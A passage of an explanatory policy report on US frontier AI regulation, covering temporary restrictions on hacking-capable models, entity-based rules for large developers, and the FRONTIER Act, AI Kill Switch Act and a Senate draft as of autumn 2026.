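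She admits that the buffer may be too short, for example if a new technique suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. She still thinks using the available time is a better strategy than concentrating on access. That leaves open what a government should do if the time runs out. If a restriction ends on a fixed date, attackers may get the capability before hospitals have repaired their systems. If it ends only when officials declare the defences ready, it may never end, because they would take the blame for an attack but probably not for waiting another month. Public criteria, such as the share of hospitals and power companies that have installed the repairs, would make it harder for officials to stall. Congress could add a final date, but would have to accept that some defences might not be ready by then.

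New models could also keep temporary restrictions from ending. Suppose hacking ability reaches a new level every four months, and defenders need six months to prepare for each. If separate teams can prepare for several levels at once, each restriction can end on time. If the same engineers have to do all the work, they will have dealt with only four of the six levels that appear in two years. The backlog will keep growing, and the restrictions will become permanent in practice. Even with enough engineers, each restriction would have to name a fixed level of ability, because a restriction on "advanced hacking models" would start again with every new release.

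Toner says many nonproliferation advocates, when pressed, turn out to want something similar, such as a delay of a year or two before open releases. If she is right, a temporary delay tied to specific defences is, of the arrangements discussed here, the one both camps could most easily support on principle, at least for hacking.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier rules apply to the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, rather than depend on whether a model is narrow or general. These companies could be identified by, for example, their annual spending on AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten of them in the United States.

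They argue that a model's features are poor guides to its danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used fewer than the 10<sup>26</sup> calculations specified in a failed California bill. Such models also improve when given more time to work on a question, without extra training. Even counting the calculations is difficult, because lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data.

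Rules that apply only to companies above a spending threshold would use a figure each company already knows, and they would continue to exempt universities and small developers as computing became cheaper. That should appeal to openness advocates. The rules could also cover a company's activities before release, which would address accidents during testing. However, they could apply to all of a large company's frontier work, in which case they would no longer be a control on a few hazardous abilities. They would also miss a university laboratory with a dangerous virus-design model. A control on pathogen data, such as the Biosecurity Data Levels, could partly fill that gap.

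The FRONTIER Act combines this approach with a computing threshold. Every developer above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Developers that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million would need a public safety plan and a yearly audit. A company with $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its precautions were adequate.

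### The bills before Congress

Two other proposals from the summer and autumn of 2026 would let the government stop a model. One is a bill announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). A news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026) gives its revenue threshold. The other is a Senate draft, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports its terms.

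| Proposal | What it covers | Who could restrict a model | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | General-purpose models above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, with more duties for bigger companies | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The most powerful systems of companies earning at least $500 million a year | Homeland security secretary | Ability to cause catastrophic harm |
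| Senate draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Federal government, subject to challenge in court | Model judged unsafe |

All three apply to general-purpose models, which is consistent with the nonproliferation camp's main point. The FRONTIER Act covers only models that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks, so it excludes specialist models. It would probably not cover a genome model trained on dangerous viruses.

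Openness advocates might worry more about the other two columns. By default, a FRONTIER Act order would also cover any version made by modifying the restricted model's weights. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. No company can shut down copies of weights it has published, so a strict reading of that requirement could stop large companies from releasing those systems openly, even if Congress never debated a ban.

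None of these proposals was close to becoming law in the autumn. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Senate talks were the most likely route to a law in 2026, but negotiators disagreed about how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

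*Toward a Federal Framework*, a CSIS comparison of AI laws and bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing company practice had become law. If Congress followed the same pattern, it might keep the FRONTIER Act's reports and audits but drop the emergency orders. It would probably also drop the clause against using other powers, so officials could again restrict a model by letter.
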